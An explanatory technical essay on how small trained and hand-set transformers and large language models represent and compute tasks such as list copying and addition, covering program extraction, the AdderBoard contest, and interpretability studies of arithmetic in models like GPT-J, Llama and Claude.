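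This only works if no number repeats, since a second 23 would produce two matches. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for lists in which numbers may repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers may not, using two checkpoints of the same training run. In the earlier program, one `select` line matches the current token, another matches the token before it, and the scores are highest where both match. In the later program, an MLP combines three consecutive tokens into a single variable before matching. Both checkpoints copied nearly perfectly, so the mechanism was still changing after the network had learned the task.

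### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and the network had to predict which symbols could come next. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many combinations of depth, width, number of heads and training settings, and kept the network that did best on longer inputs. In the table, a network counts as generalizing if it reached at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

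| Tasks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network generalized | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, network did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, network generalized | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, network did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without generalization were parity, binary addition and copying a string with repeats.

The failures in the second and fourth rows are weaker evidence than they look, because some of these networks hadn't learned their task even at the training lengths. The addition network got only 50% of short inputs right, and one of the formal-language networks got 68%. A short program for the task can't match the outputs of a network that makes so many mistakes.

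A further experiment avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones, and looked for programs that matched them on the short inputs only. The method now succeeded on three of the networks but still failed on the other three. Yet a short program that solves the task would match all six on more than 99% of those inputs. So in the three failures, the method couldn't find a short description of the network's mechanism, even though a short description of its answers exists.

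Generalization and successful decompilation are also less closely linked when the networks are not hand-picked. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the first row. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups were not identical.

| Task | Generalized, of 10 | Decompiled, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
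| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeated numbers | 8 | 9 |

Only one of the ten counting networks generalized, so the eight successes out of eight came from the best networks found, not from typical training results. But when decompilation worked, the results were fairly consistent. All ten networks for finding the most frequent letter gave the same program.

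### Lines and bits

The reduction of the exact D-RASP program from 16,201,616 lines to 3 overstates how much the network was compressed. With GPT-2's usual proportions, the four-layer network has only about 3.2 million weights, so the exact program has about five lines for every weight.

A fairer starting point is the raw weight length, which is about 100 million bits for the four-layer network and 27 million for the one-layer network. The three-line program is far shorter, at about 120 characters, or just under 1,000 bits, if the library of primitives counts as part of the language. In Python, `max(x,key=x.count)` gives the same answers, except when there are ties, in 144 bits.

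Most of the other programs are longer than their line counts indicate, because a single line can contain a whole matrix or MLP. Across the published programs, Huang and colleagues replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations with primitives.

| Task | Lines | Largest parts without a primitive | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 3 | none | 99% or more |
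| Strings with an even number of a's | 5 | an MLP | 100% |
| Sorting | 5 | an MLP and a table of over 22,000 attention scores | 90% |
| Copying, no repeated pairs (later checkpoint) | 9 | a table of over 16 million attention scores | 91% |

In the program for an even number of a's, the first two lines only find where the string begins. The MLP in the third line then performs the entire task by computing whether the distance from there is even.

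In the sorting program, the attention table favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP picks the strongest candidate. This explains clearly how the network sorts, but at the usual proportions the MLP has about half a million weights, more than half of the network's total. The program sorts 90% of lists correctly, while the network sorted between 97.8% and 100% correctly across the three length ranges tested. The 72-bit expression `sorted(x)` agrees with the network whenever the network is right, so it describes the network's answers better than the extracted program does.

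The copying program uses a table that compares every possible run of three tokens with every other. With 16 possible tokens, there are 4,096 such runs, so the table has 4,096², or 16.8 million, entries, about ten times the number of weights in the network. A person can describe the table's pattern in a sentence, but the library has no primitive for it. Storing the program with the table written out would take more space than storing the weights.

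The 90% threshold also means that the three-line program only approximately describes the network's answers. For strings of 150 letters, even a 1% mismatch covers about 10²¹⁰ strings, far too many to list as exceptions.

Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense. It is strict because a single wrong token in a long output counts as a mismatch, but lenient because they apply it before the last simplifications. Replacing matrices with primitives lowered the match accuracy of two published programs to 80% and 86%, although for both tasks a different network gave a program that stayed above 90%.

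### What the failures mean

Huang and colleagues don't claim their method works on every trained network. They argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on heuristics that no short D-RASP program can express, so a failed decompilation is a finding about the network rather than a fault in the method. They accept that the method could also miss an existing short program, for example if layer normalization is essential, but they consider this uncommon among networks that generalize.

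The formal languages make that last claim doubtful. Five of the 14 networks that generalized could not be decompiled, and all five had scored 100% at every length tested. One of them handles brackets nested at most three deep. The networks for depths two, four and twelve could all be decompiled, and depth three is unlikely to need a different kind of algorithm. The obstacle was layer normalization, which this network needed.

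Another of the five networks learned a version of Flipflop, which C-RASP can't express, and scored perfectly on inputs three times the training length. Huang and colleagues note that the failure to extract a program agrees with the theory, and they suggest that the network scored so well because the test strings weren't designed to be hard. They may be right, since Flipflop networks have failed on harder tests elsewhere. But until this network is given a harder test, its score counts against the prediction that transformers don't generalize to longer inputs on tasks C-RASP can't express.

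They chose networks that generalize because the conjecture predicts that those networks contain short programs. The results support the prediction for many of the tasks but don't show how often training produces a network that contains a short program.

Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on a language model. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training text is so varied. But they consider it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, and they point to induction heads as a sign of this.

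## Hand-set and trained transformers for ten-digit addition

Transformers with fewer than a hundred parameters can learn to add ten-digit decimal numbers without an error in 10,010 tests, whereas Huang and colleagues' binary addition network got only half of its short inputs right. These small transformers came from AdderBoard, a contest started in 2026 by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Giannou and colleagues' looped transformer paper. He had first asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do the task. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and OpenAI's Codex one with 1,644, and he then invited others to do better.

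The contest ranks trained networks separately from hand-set ones, whose weights a person or an AI system works out directly. The hand-set list suggests how small a network can be and still add ten-digit numbers, and the trained list suggests how small it can be and still learn to do so through training.

### The rules

The network has to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. To qualify, it must get at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs right. The test script also tries ten edge cases, including the longest chains of carries. The network needs at least one attention layer and must write its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. The code around the network may not do any of the addition. Papailiopoulos's criterion is that the same code should work for a different task with different weights.

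A parameter counts once, however many times the network uses it. Learned position codes count, but fixed ones are free.

A network could meet the 99% threshold even if it lost every carry that passes through three or more pairs of digits adding up to 9. Such pairs pass a carry from the right on to the left, and only about 0.3% of random additions have a carry that passes through three or more of them. Most of the smallest entries score 100%, which is stronger evidence, but 10,000 random pairs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.03%, or 3 × 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁰ possible pairs.

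### From 6,080 parameters to 5

In April 2026 the board's smallest trained network had 62 parameters and its smallest hand-set one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, which the board's list did not yet include. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-set network with 5, and gives the previous hand-set record as 10, or 6 if one accepts a disputed entry.

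| Parameters | Weights | Accuracy | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | trained | 100% | two layers, width 16 |
| 1,644 | trained | 99.04% | one token for each pair of digits |
| 311 | trained | 99.999% | large matrices replaced by products of narrow ones |
| 62 | trained | 100% | three numbers generate all the digit embeddings |
| 57 | trained | 100% | one matrix used in three places |
| 36 | hand-set | 100% | attention falls tenfold with each position |
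| 10 | hand-set | 100% | one layer, width 2, with shared weights |
| 5 | hand-set | 100% | one number for each digit embedding |

Several early entrants found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. Later entrants trained networks less than a tenth of that size, so the drop reflected the designs and training methods of the time rather than a limit on transformers.

### A hand-set network with five parameters

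An AI agent designed Ganesan's network from the rules in eight minutes, at a cost of $1.05. The network has one layer with two attention heads. Its input is the digits of the first number, lowest digit first, then a 0, the digits of the second number, another 0, and whatever part of the answer it has already written. It embeds each digit as a single number, the digit times ω = 2π/10, an angle of 36° per unit.

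1. **Digit alignment.** The position codes repeat every 11 tokens, so matching digits of the two numbers and the answer have the same code. When the network is about to write a digit, its current position is the answer digit before it. The first head looks one step further round the cycle and finds the two digits it has to add.
2. **Digit sum.** The head averages the two angles, and a weight of 2 turns the average into their sum.
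3. **Carry.** The second head looks at the positions that match the current one, which hold the previous pair of digits and the answer digit just written. It combines them into (*s* − *o*)/3, where *s* is the sum of the previous pair and *o* is the digit written. A steep sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1, gives a carry of 1 if the result is above 1.5 and 0 if it is below.
4. **Answer.** The score for each candidate digit *k* is cos(ω(*a* + *b* + carry − *k*)), where *a* and *b* are the current pair. This is highest when *k* is the last digit of the sum.

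The transformer can work out the carry from the previous pair's sum, *s*, and the digit it just wrote, *o*. If the previous pair produced no carry, *o* is *s* or *s* + 1, so *s* − *o* is 0 or −1. If it did produce one, *o* is 10 lower, so *s* − *o* is 10 or 9. The sum *s* alone is not enough, because a pair that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.

For 58 + 67, the first pair is 8 and 7, which add up to 15. At 36° per unit, 15 is 540°, the same direction as 5 × 36° = 180°, so the network writes 5. The next pair adds up to 11. The second head computes (15 − 5)/3 = 3.33, which indicates a carry, so the total is 12 and the network writes 2. In the third place both digits are 0, but (11 − 2)/3 = 3 indicates another carry, so the network writes 1, giving 125.

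The scores have the same form as in Fourier multiplication, here modulo 10 with a single frequency. Each embedding is the angle itself instead of its cosine and sine, and attention can add angles by averaging them, so the network doesn't need to multiply waves.

The five parameters are ω, the sharpness of the attention (60), the steepness of the sigmoid (30), the carry threshold (1.5ω) and the weight of 2. The network got all 10,010 additions right with each of three random seeds. There is also reason to expect correct answers on untested additions, because each new digit depends only on the current pair of digits, the previous pair and whether the previous pair received a carry, which makes 20,000 combinations. Attention to other positions adds a slight error. If the sharpness multiplies the cosine of the phase difference, a position one step out of phase gets about 1/14,000 as much attention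 as a matching one, which can change the digit sum by only a few thousandths.

### A trained network with 57 parameters

Zarechnev's network, which he developed with Anthropic's Claude, also has one layer and reads the lowest digit first. Its residual stream is five numbers wide, with two for the digit and three for the position.

To align digits, the network gives matching digits of the two numbers and the answer the same fixed position code. A single learned matrix converts these codes into both queries and keys. This alone would make attention symmetric, with the same score in both directions between any two positions. A learned rotation of 28° between queries and keys breaks the symmetry and lets the head attend in a particular direction. Ganesan's design instead gets its one-step shift from a fixed phase.

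The ten digits lie 7.7° apart on an arc of a circle. If the head attends equally to two digits, the midpoint between them lies in a direction that depends only on their sum, as in the pizza algorithm. The arc covers only 69.3°, so the network avoids that algorithm's difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

A two-neuron MLP layer then detects carries. A final matrix reduces the residual stream to two numbers, and the network scores each digit by comparing these numbers with that digit's point on the arc.

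Zarechnev gives two accounts of how the network handles carries. In the introduction, he writes that it must work them out by looking ahead through the input digits because it can't pass them through its earlier outputs. Later he writes that reusing weights led to a different mechanism during training, one that does pass carries through the outputs. This is possible because the network has already written the lower digits, and Ganesan's network works this way. Accuracy tests can't show which account is right for the trained network.

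He also concludes that carry detection needs two neurons, because training with one reached only 60% accuracy on individual digits. Ganesan's network, however, detects carries with a single sigmoid. This may be because a sigmoid is already a smooth step from 0 to 1, while the trained network's neurons keep rising, so it takes two of them to make a step that levels off.

### Sharing weights

The count of 57 depends heavily on reuse. The table compares it with the number of weights the same network would have if every matrix and code were written out separately.

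| Part | Counted | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 3 | 20 |
| Position codes | 6 | 42 |
| Queries and keys | 13 | 24 |
| Values | 0 | 10 |
| Attention output | 10 | 25 |
| MLP | 10 | 20 |
| Normalization | 5 | 15 |
| Output scores | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 57 | 186 |

The network computes the attention values with its final matrix, so they add no parameters. It also uses that matrix as the second matrix of the MLP, and it uses the digit embeddings for both the input and the output scores.

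Zarechnev reached this design in twelve steps from a 242-parameter network, often by looking at what training had produced. One version placed the digits on an ellipse whose two axes differed by only 0.5%, so he replaced it with a circle, which needed one fewer parameter. In another, one row of the query matrix was close to zero, so he removed it. The learned position codes had settled near a regular spiral, so he fixed them to one. Every parameter of the final network starts from a random value, but its architecture includes some of the structure found in earlier training runs.

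He couldn't plan these steps in advance, because a restriction that failed in a larger network could work in a smaller one. Sharing the normalization weights reduced accuracy to 61.5% when the residual stream was six numbers wide, but did no harm when it was five. The value and output matrices were dissimilar before he merged them (cosine similarity −0.30), but training still produced a solution that used one matrix for both.

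### What training needed

Random additions rarely contain long carry chains, so a network gets little training on them. The five-digit addition model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) learned faster after its researchers added extra carry chains to the training data. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries, then reduced that share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. He also began with short numbers and increased their length.

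An earlier version of this curriculum used 30% and removed the extra examples whenever accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, and the cycle repeated. About one random seed in ten produced a network that could add, compared with three out of three under the new schedule. That comparison involves networks of 75 and 74 parameters. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists only one seed that works. With that seed, the network grokked at step 44,000 of 60,000, and the run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

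At 75 parameters, some seeds succeeded and others failed with the same architecture, so suitable weights existed even for the failed runs. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence about what a network can represent. Shaw and colleagues' optimizers also failed to find an existing solution for parity.

### The gap between hand-set and trained networks

Zarechnev took the hand-set designs he knew of, with 36 to 40 parameters, as the "representational floor" for this task. He divided the trained network's 57 parameters by 40 to get an overhead of 1.43, which he attributed to not knowing the solution in advance. The same calculation gives 5.7 and 11.4 against the hand-set networks with 10 and 5 parameters. These ratios are higher because those networks are smaller than the designs he knew of, not because training got worse.

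The ratio also compares different architectures. Isolating the effect of training would require hand-setting the weights of Zarechnev's architecture or training Ganesan's from random values. Nobody has reported either experiment, so we can't use the contest results to separate the effect of training from the effect of a better design.

Ordinary training probably can't produce some hand-set designs. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the 36-parameter network, which writes the highest digit first. Its attention falls by a factor of ten with each position, so the digits get weights in proportion to 1, 10, 100 and so on. The network adds both numbers and subtracts the digits it has already written, leaving the part of the sum still to write. It then picks the digit that best fits this remainder. The designer doubts that a transformer could learn this, partly because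 the scores are so large that training would probably be unstable.

Hand-setting weights can still be useful where training works poorly. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had an AI agent write an exact calculator into weights and attach it to a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed.

### What the parameter counts leave out

The 36-parameter network stores an entire 11-digit sum in one number. A 32-bit number holds only about seven decimal digits accurately, so the network needs 64-bit numbers. If each parameter is also stored in 64 bits, the raw weight length is 2,304 bits, which is more than the 1,824 bits for the trained network's 57 parameters at 32 bits each.

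*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer can add longer numbers without more layers or greater width if its precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The precision of the 36-parameter design must grow much faster, by one digit for each additional digit of the sum.

The parameter count for that design also depends on what counts as a parameter. It has 95 nonzero weights, or 36 if identity matrices are excluded and repeated values count once. The designer estimates that it could reach 22 with a different mixture of position codes, and about 12 if the embeddings were excluded too. The code of *TinyAdder* includes a version with nine parameters, described in its header as pushing the rules.

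Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a stricter rival contest, which counts fixed parameters as well as trained ones, along with most other stored tables of numbers. As described, the count covers only stored numbers, so a constant typed into the code would still be left out.

Ganesan's agents found that loophole on AdderBoard. In a later session, they took two and a half minutes to reduce the five-parameter network to one parameter by writing 60, 30, 1.5 and 2 into the code as constants, without changing the network's calculations. The agents pointed out that a reviewer might see these constants as weights hidden in the architecture. Under a stricter count, the network still had five parameters.

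The architecture contains task-specific information even without a loophole. In Ganesan's network, the position codes repeat every 11 tokens because each number takes up ten digits and a 0. These codes solve the problem of aligning the digits, but they don't count as parameters. Zarechnev's network similarly gives matching digits the same code. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, suggests that a recurrent network could probably do the task with fewer than ten parameters, since it needs little more than one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. Its architecture already provides the repeated step from one digit to the next.

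### The five-parameter network in bits

Writing the whole network as a program is one way to include the architecture. A Python function that takes the tokens so far and returns the ten scores of Ganesan's network needs about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, if the numerical library counts as part of the language. The five parameters take only 12 of those characters (`pi/5`, `60`, `30`, `1.5` and `2`). The rest specify the position codes, the two heads, the carry gate and the cosine scores.

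| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| `a+b` | 24 |
| Weights of the one-parameter version | 32 |
| Weights of the five-parameter version | 160 |
| Python function for either version | about 1,600 |
| Weights of the trained 57-parameter network | 1,824 |
| Weights of Claude Code's first network | 194,560 |
| Answer table | 3.4 × 10²¹ |

The Python function is about 67 times as long as `a+b`, although the one-parameter network seems almost as simple as `a+b` when judged by its weights. Moving four numbers from the weights to the code doesn't shorten the function. Neither description includes the code that converts numbers to reversed digits, and the Python function also needs a short loop to generate the answer.

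The five weights contain less than 160 bits of information. If the rest of the network is exact, any ω between about 0.60 and 0.65 gives the right digit every time, so 0.63 works as well as 2π/10. The sharpness and steepness only have to be large enough.

For the trained networks, the architecture code counts in addition to the weights. An ordinary transformer's code is long, but it works for many tasks and contains little information about addition. A large network with standard code must therefore store most of its solution in its weights. In the smallest entries, the designer has written most of the solution into the architecture. A parameter count fairly measures a network's information about its task only when the competing networks share an architecture that was fixed before anyone chose the task.

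## Arithmetic inside large language models

Unlike the AdderBoard networks, which learn only to add, a large language model learns to predict the next token in general text. Sums are a small part of that text, so training is not guaranteed to leave an addition program in the weights. Researchers have looked for one mainly in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They have mostly used sums in which each number, including the answer, is a single token.

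### Waves and a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After further training (fine-tuning) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, the model got 99.74% of the test questions right.

Multiplying the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix shows how much that layer raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. Most of these changes are the sum of a few waves. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers. Long waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size. A wave of period 520 is only 0.007% lower at 109 than at the correct answer,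 108, so it can't single out 108, but the short waves separate neighbouring numbers easily.

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They classed waves with periods up to 10.4 as short. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
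| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore contribute most to estimating the answer's size, and the attention layers contribute most to computing remainders. The errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6.

The short waves come from pretraining on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on the sums alone, it developed no short waves and reached only 94.44% accuracy. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% this way, but 100% with each of five random seeds when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. The modular addition networks learned waves without any pretraining, but their sums wrap around, unlike those in ordinary addition.

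Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. They gave each model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a model's representation of a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine of *a* at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *a* increases, each cosine and sine pair traces a circle while *a* itself moves along a line, so they call the shape a helix.

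"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add by rotation, as in Fourier multiplication. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible next tokens. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 100 are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add to 342°, the angle for 95.

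| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Property of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

Only the position along the line separates 95 from 195. If the four waves had equal weight, 95 would score 4 and its neighbour 94 only 1.1, but 85 and 105 would each score 3.8. If this account is right, most errors should be off by 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9%. Forgetting a carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more likely when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

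The main test of the helix, activation patching, runs GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaces that number's activations at one layer with those for the right number, and measures how much the right answer's score rises. At the best layer the rise was 8.34. Using the fitted helix in place of the real activations gave 7.21, or 86% as much, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. These figures measure the effect on the answer, not the variance explained in the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

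The addition step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark found MLPs that turn the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of waves inside them. The helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and that model may also use other methods.

### Partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct answers for a given operation.

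Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one of the inputs, or to whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to rules of this kind. Their criterion was loose, requiring only that the inputs that most activate a neuron overlap by more than 60% with those the rule covers.

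"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, a combination of simple rules that each favour certain answers. For 36 + 59, for example, one rule might favour odd numbers, another multiples of 5, and a third the numbers from 90 to 110. Only 95 and 105 satisfy all three, and a fourth rule for the range 80 to 100 would leave 95. No neuron needs to compute the sum, because more rules support the right answer than any other.

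Switching off every neuron that follows a particular rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It lowered accuracy less on other problems. The rules evidently overlap enough that the model can often solve a problem without one of them. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training that Nikankin and colleagues tested. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

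In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, units that each respond to a recognizable property of the text. The trace shows parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another uses a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, these paths favour 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

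The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. The size estimate remained, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the trace leaves something out. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, which is the method people learn at school but doesn't match the trace. Anthropic says its tracing method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

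### Where the accounts agree and conflict

These accounts largely describe different parts of one mechanism. The helix describes the vectors that pass between layers, and the heuristics describe the neurons that take those vectors as input. A neuron that responds to one part of the period-10 circle implements a rule about last digits, and one that responds to the line or the period-100 circle implements a rule about size. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas made of a line and these waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The long and short waves in GPT-2-XL resemble the size and last-digit paths in Claude.

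The main disagreement is over whether the parts make up a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one procedure that applies to every pair of numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues propose many rules, each with its own gaps. Nikankin's team found that slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, though they had expected the opposite. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or raised the right number too weakly.

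The two proposals differ greatly in length. If each of the 3,200 rules took 50 bits, the bag for addition would take 160,000 bits. A table of all sums up to 1,000 takes about 5 million bits, and the program `a+b` takes 24 bits. On this rough estimate, the bag is far shorter than the table but thousands of times longer than the program. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion that the models neither memorize sums nor follow a robust algorithm.

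The answer may also depend on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark report neurons in Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those they saw in GPT-J. Some features in Claude respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, which doesn't fit any of the four periods. Even in GPT-J, the main line along which numbers lie breaks at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may not extend to longer ones.

### Carries in longer sums

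Longer numbers take several tokens, and a language model normally writes the highest digit of the answer first. It therefore has to account for a carry before writing the lower digits that produce it. The smallest AdderBoard networks avoid this problem by writing the lowest digit first.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, and found a circuit that carries information from the next column to the digit the model is about to write. They confirmed the circuit's role by intervening on it.

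Looking one column ahead is enough to find the first digit of 36 + 59. The last digits add up to 15, so there is a carry, and the first digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. One column is not enough for 147 + 255 = 402 or 147 + 252 = 399. In both, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the last column determines whether the answer begins with 4 or 3. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain when its digits add up to 9, which happens in 10% of cases for random digits. With three numbers, the carry is uncertain in 20% of cases, when the column's total is 8, 9, 18 or 19. This agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the method works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

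In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity. This quantity is the total of the column immediately to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on, and its whole-number part is the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the quantity is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, it is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so the carry is 0.

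A little noise could push either value across 1 and change the digit by one. Most of Qwen3-4B's errors are of this kind, and they are more frequent when the value is near a whole number, as expected under the proposal. For 36 + 59, the value is 1.5, which is as far as possible from a whole number. Looking one column ahead is equivalent to keeping only the first term of the same sum, and that term is 0.9 in both three-digit examples.

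Wen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's activations. From a single activation vector, the classifiers could often recover both the right digit and the wrong one the model was about to output. Checking the column total against the estimated carry corrected many of the errors, so the activations contained much of the information needed to produce the right digit, but the model didn't use it correctly.

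Other studies suggest that models use separate components for each digit position. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes circuits specific to the units, tens and hundreds digits in sums such as 347 + 231. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work that found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used them to explain single-digit mistakes.

Small transformers can learn to carry properly. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, found the full carrying algorithm in small networks trained on addition, but only suggestive evidence of it in three 7-billion-parameter language models. Satariyan (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the position of the space to represent the incoming carry. Satariyan suggests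 that large language models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically. The experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't test it on a language model.

### Induction heads

The best-known short procedure inside language models is carried out by induction heads and does not involve numbers. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. After "The cat sat on the mat", for example, a second "The cat" makes "sat" more likely. Huang and colleagues extracted the same two-step mechanism from a network that copies lists.

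*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads to predict artificial sequences. With all of these heads switched off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

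The weights behind an induction head can also have a short description, at least in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the weights of a modified two-layer transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace while it trains on a minimal task, so 19 coordinates specify every weight once the subspace is known. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

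In large models, the A–B rule only approximates what induction heads do. A two-line program can describe their literal copying but not all of their behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads contribute to learning from context in general, and acknowledges that the term "induction head" first referred to a loose cluster of behaviours.

A transformer can also use one procedure to supply inputs to another. Exoo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, what is b + 19?", modulo 59. A modified induction head fetches the variable's value, and an MLP does the addition. The same MLP works whether the problem gives the numbers directly or through variables. On its own, the adding circuit got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%).

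In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and academic references. In one reference, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

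### The cost of a local program

A local program describes a model's answers on a limited set of inputs. A full description includes the program, a rule for when it applies, and a list of the cases in which the model answers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model all 10,000 two-digit sums in a fixed wording, which allows a rough estimate of the description's size for `a+b`. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right and GPT-J 80.5%, so a program that adds correctly has 200 exceptions for Llama3.1-8B and 1,950 for GPT-J.

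The table assumes that every wrong answer is a number from 0 to 198 and that the errors follow no pattern. GPT-J sometimes gives an answer that isn't a number, which would take more bits to record.

| Part | Llama3.1-8B, in bits | GPT-J, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `a+b` | 24 | 24 |
| Code to recognize the wording and read the numbers | 800 | 600 |
| List of the sums the model gets wrong | 1,410 | 7,110 |
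| The wrong answers | 1,530 | 14,900 |
| Total | 3,760 | 22,600 |
| Answer table | 76,400 | 76,400 |

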